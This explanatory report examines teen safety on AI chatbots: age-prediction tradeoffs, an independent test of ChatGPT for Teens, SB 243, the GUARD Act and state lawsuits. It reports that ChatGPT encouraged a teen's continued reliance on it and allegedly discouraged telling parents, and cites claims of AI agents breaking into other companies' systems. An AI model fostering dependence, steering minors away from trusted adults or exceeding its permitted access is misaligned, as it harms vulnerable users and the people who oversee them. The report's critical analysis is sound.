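A made-up example shows why these complaints are hard to avoid. If a service has 20 million users and 10% of them are minors, it has 2 million minors and 18 million adults. An age model that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, and miss 200,000 minors. Adults would make up a third of everyone flagged, despite the low error rate, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

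An age model usually produces a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats someone as a minor. A stricter, lower threshold misses fewer minors but flags more adults by mistake. The first and third rows below use invented error rates to illustrate this tradeoff.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
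| Looser | 70% | 600,000 | 180,000 (1%) | 11% |
| As in the example | 90% | 200,000 | 900,000 (5%) | 33% |
| Stricter | 97% | 60,000 | 2,700,000 (15%) | 58% |

In this example, moving from the middle row to the strict one protects another 140,000 minors but inconveniences another 1.8 million adults. Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, though a better model could.

Age verification only corrects the error of placing adults in the teen version, because those adults have a reason to complain and a way to prove their age. A 14-year-old placed in the adult version has neither, and may well prefer to stay there. This is a good argument for Altman's rule of treating users as minors when their age is in doubt, provided that verification is easy and the company does not keep the documents.

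### An independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the age model estimates to be under 18, get it automatically, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features, and does not include a new model. It adds homework help, more controls for parents and a rule that ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings.

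Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" seven weeks later. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the group's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, is based on more than 4,000 prompts. The testers sent about half before the launch and half after it, on similar accounts, to see what the launch had changed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. In this case, the funding plainly did not lead to a favorable rating.

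Some of ChatGPT's safeguards worked. It refused all the sexual and romantic role play that testers asked for directly, and generally did not facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The psychiatrists and other clinicians who reviewed its replies thought much of the advice was sound.

ChatGPT was less reliable at sending teenagers to other people for help. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT gave one in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% after it, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell more clearly, from 33% to 23%. It fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm. The share of replies that encouraged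 the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause. OpenAI said its own, larger dataset showed more hotline information reaching minors over the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). That increase could come from more teenagers using ChatGPT, or from more accounts being flagged as minors, even if each conversation had become less likely to include a hotline.

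The sharpest dispute was over the parental alerts. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and wrote as teenagers in explicit crisis for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than the required three hours and some for more. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, told NPR that "several" of the accounts linked for more than three hours still triggered no alert (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

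The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how alarming a message is. The evidence for this is weak, because the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks. That also gave them plenty of time to activate, so OpenAI's explanation fits them equally well.

The Youth AI Safety Institute report's findings on parent alerts are harder for OpenAI to answer. Testers used two linked accounts for weeks and sent 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, but parents got four alerts. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour but did not say when the conversation had taken place. Parents might stop reading alerts if they got one for every such prompt, but three days is too long to wait for an alert about a child in crisis.

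To test age prediction, the institute registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote as young teenagers for seven days. It sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, some of which said the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but no account moved to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime, so the model might still have caught these accounts after the test ended. But the test shows that a child who lies about their age can spend at least a week outside the teen version, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise to "play it safe" when in doubt.

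The launch also did little to make ChatGPT less like a friend. When told that a teenager's friends thought the teenager talked to it too much, ChatGPT replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used before the launch. It reliably suggested talking to an adult when a teenager described trouble with another person, but rarely when the trouble was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. Reminders to take a break appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each topic could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing one.

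### Privacy, adult freedom and lost support

Better age assurance requires more data about everyone, including adults. Altman argued in September 2025 that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection given to conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. Yet OpenAI's age model uses the topics of those conversations. Altman called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought they were worth it. If Persona does delete documents within a week, the check is probably a smaller risk than the months of intimate chats that a service keeps anyway.

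Altman wanted adults to be able to ask ChatGPT for flirtatious talk or for help with a story that depicts a suicide. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses these options until Persona confirms their age. This loss is mostly temporary, but the burden is heavier for people who have no suitable ID or who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Alerts to parents are a harder problem because some parents are a danger to their children. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's fictional teenagers, Amara, was a suicidal 14-year-old with a dead mother and an abusive father. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but in real life the alert would have gone to her father. OpenAI's early plans included letting a teenager choose a trusted contact with a parent's oversight, but that would still give a father like Amara's a say. A case like this needs a trained person to decide whom to call.

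Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat was a loss for teenagers who had done well with it, such as Aaron in Lucas's feature, and may have been a relief for those who wrote on Reddit that they could not stop. The company could not easily tell the two groups apart, and several families were suing it over harm to minors, so it had good reason to remove the chats for both. But it gave them only about four weeks to find someone to talk to instead.

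## What lawmakers and regulators have done

Character.AI and OpenAI designed most of these safeguards themselves and can change them. Lawmakers and regulators have tried to impose outside limits by requiring companies to disclose information and take precautions, barring minors from AI companions, and punishing deceptive claims about safety.

### The parents' testimony

Three parents testified on 16 September 2025 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Field covered the hearing in the same article as Altman's promises about teenagers. She quoted Matthew Raine calling ChatGPT a "suicide coach" and demanding that OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o unless it could guarantee the model was safe.

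*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025) reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in Adam's chats, six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, or very roughly once for every dozen mentions. This is not a true rate, because one reply can mention suicide several times and a referral may mention it too.

Megan Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). A Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe said that the app was rated 12+ when her son downloaded it in 2023. She said that after she sued, Character.AI forced the family into private arbitration under a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

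Field also reported that Common Sense Media's Torney said three in four teenagers currently use AI companions. The group's own survey supports roughly that figure for teenagers who had ever used one, but not for current users.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened its study of companion chatbots a few days before the hearing, and California's bill was already well advanced by then. The hearing's clearest result came six weeks later, when Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, introduced a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors.

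### Disclosure and precautions

Companies know far more than parents or regulators about how their chatbots affect teenagers. Disclosure rules are based on the idea that companies will take more care if they have to share what they know, and that users are safer if they know they are talking to a machine.

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for and limit harm to minors. It also asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. The answers could show, for instance, what evidence Altman had for saying that very few users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT.

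The Verge's report *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots’ impact on kids* (Feiner, 2025) correctly described the orders as part of a study, not an enforcement action. The orders gave the companies 45 days to respond and did not require them to change their products, though Feiner noted that the commission could open an enforcement case later.

California went further in October 2025 with Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) explains that the law applies to any operator that offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) describes the covered chatbots as "capable of relationships with users". That description could include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

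Operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicidal content. If they know a user is a minor, they must limit sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is an AI.

Some operators must send annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027, according to Particle News. That date is consistent with Skadden's account of duties phased in until then. The Verge's *New California law requires AI to tell you it’s AI* (2025) wrongly reported that the requirement would apply "starting next year", meaning 2026.

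The Verge's article also leaves out who can sue. TechInformed reported that users can sue if they show that a violation injured them. Particle News reported that damages are at least $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. A family could therefore sue over a missing crisis protocol without persuading a court that a chatbot is a defective product, although it would still have to connect the violation to an injury.

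The main weakness of disclosure is that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine. The teenagers who wrote on Reddit about being addicted to Character.AI knew they were using a chatbot. A reminder every three hours also comes too late for most people, since Character.AI's average user spent less than 90 minutes a day on the service. The crisis protocol is probably the more useful part of the law because it concerns what the chatbot does when someone is in danger.

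A disclosure requirement is easier to defend on free-speech grounds than a ban because users can still talk to the chatbot. The limits on sexual and suicidal content are more vulnerable to a challenge, especially since Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

Some opponents of a ban prefer this approach. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. The paper counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would make compliance harder while doing little to protect children. Some child-safety groups thought California had done too little and withdrew their support for its bill over exemptions, Particle News reported, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill.

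### A ban on companions for minors

Supporters of a ban believe the relationship itself can harm a child, even if every reply is polite and every warning is in place. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. It required age checks for all chatbots but barred minors only from AI companions. The Verge's article, *Senators propose banning teens from using AI chatbots* (Roth, 2025), incorrectly said that the bill would bar everyone under 18 from AI chatbots.

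Roth's mistake mattered less than it might seem because the original definition was broad. The US Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* initially defined a companion as a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A court could have decided that ChatGPT facilitates all of these.

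The Judiciary Committee approved a narrower version unanimously on 30 April 2026, with bereaved parents watching, according to Senator Hawley’s office. Under the Senate's revised text (2026), a companion must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also do at least one of the following:

- show persistent affection or attachment, or engage in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures;
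- have a persistent persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

Character.AI's characters clearly meet this definition. ChatGPT is a harder case because it has no fictional persona, but Adam Raine confided his feelings to it for months. If a court treated ChatGPT as a companion because of such conversations, OpenAI would have to keep minors out or build a version that does not respond to emotional disclosures. That version could also turn away a teenager who needs help.

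The bill would now require age checks only for AI companions. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until users proved they were adults, and repeat the checks periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough. Acceptable evidence includes a government ID, or age information from a bank, app store or operating system that has already checked the user's government ID. The bill also allows any other "commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether someone is an adult, which might include a model that estimates age if it were accurate enough.

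The committee raised the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. It also narrowed a proposed crime from covering chatbots that encourage or promote suicide to covering only those that solicit, induce or coerce minors into it. Prosecutors would probably struggle to apply the new wording to a message as ambiguous as the last one Sewell Setzer received.

The digital-rights group EFF acknowledges the new definition is better but says it could still cover a customer service bot that responds to frustration with empathy. This example is weak because the bill exempts chatbots that give only limited replies and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. EFF's privacy objection is stronger, since adults would have to link their identity to a service where they may discuss their most private thoughts. Millions of Americans also have no current government ID or account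 at a major bank. The bill requires companies to limit the data they collect and forbids them to sell or share it, but having to provide it may still deter people.

The bill would give parents no way to opt out. EFF gives the example of a family that wants an isolated teenager to practise social interaction with a chatbot, much as Aaron did in Lucas's feature. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, also objects that the bill cuts parents out, and argues that companions can help minors as tutors or coaches. A supporter could reply that parents of the teenagers in the lawsuits often did not know their children were using a companion, so leaving the choice to parents would not have protected those children.

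The free-speech objection is also serious. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. AI companions fall between these categories because they can produce sexual content but also tell stories or help with homework. Congress would have a stronger case for keeping minors away from sexual role play than from every fictional character that simulates a friendship.

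A national ban would make teenagers less likely to switch to competitors, the problem Character.AI's chief executive described when the company restricted its own service, because competitors in the US would have to follow the same rule. Teenagers could still move to foreign services that ignore American law, or to general-purpose chatbots that the ban's definition doesn't cover.

The GUARD Act was still waiting for a Senate vote in June 2026, ITIF reported, and it does not appear to have become law since. In August a Senate committee approved four other child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. The proposals conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will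 lapse.

In November, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin also introduced a bill to protect families' access to the courts. It would stop companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force cases about minors harmed online into arbitration, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The hearing that week was about the gaming platform Roblox, but the bill addresses the same problem Jane Doe described. It would also complement the GUARD Act, which does not give families a right to sue.

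### Deceptive claims about safety

States can also act without a new chatbot law, because consumer protection law already bars companies from misleading people about what they sell. A state usually does not have to prove that the deception caused a particular death. Feiner quoted FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who in September 2025 called chatbots "products like any other" whose makers must obey consumer protection laws.

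On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida also wants to hold OpenAI CEO Sam Altman personally liable.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they were harmful. They say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings were part of this false impression. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

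Arizona alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, as reported in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The states want civil penalties, damages, deletion of data and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

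That reply does not fully answer the charge, because ChatGPT could be safer than its competitors and still be less safe than OpenAI claimed. But the states will need to identify specific promises and show that they were misleading. OpenAI's public admission in August 2025 about long conversations helps it against claims about what it said afterwards.

The suits also cover much more than children, including tax advice and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. The states want to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves, and Idaho even refers in its complaint to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". These issues have little to do with whether parents were misled about a chatbot their child used, though they may be important.

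Oregon sued OpenAI over child safety in November, bringing the number of states that have done so to ten (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI company, over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Unlike the FTC's 2025 orders, these subpoenas are part of an investigation that could lead to enforcement.

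The main objection to this approach is that a company can comply by promising less. If OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, the company would be harder to sue for deception, but ChatGPT would be no safer. Companies might also publish less about their safeguards if every claim could become evidence against them.

### A 14-year-old who claims to be 19

California requires a role-play service to have a protocol for suicidal content whatever the user's age. But when a 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old spends every evening with a romantic character, the three-hour reminders and limits on sexual content apply only if the company knows the user is a minor. The teenager might mention being in eighth grade, but a court would have to decide whether a remark to a character counts as the company's knowledge. The rule also gives companies a reason not to check users' ages,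 because a company that uses a model to estimate them may take on duties that a less careful competitor avoids.

The GUARD Act would most directly address teenagers who lie about their age. Services would have to freeze an account until the user proved they were an adult. A 14-year-old who borrowed a parent's ID or used a parent's app store account might still get through. The bill also wouldn't stop a teenager from continuing the same romance with a chatbot that fell outside its definition.

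The outcome of a deception suit would depend on what the company had promised. If it told parents that minors could not reach romantic characters while knowing that a false birth date would get them in, a state would have a good case. A company that openly said it did not check ages would be much harder to sue for deception, though children would be in the same danger. A suit would also probably come long after a child's conversations with the chatbot.

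In November 2026, 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats in the company's bankruptcy, TechSpot reported. The company promised to exclude minors' chats, but those of a 14-year-old registered as 19 would still go to the buyer unless its age model had identified the user as a minor.
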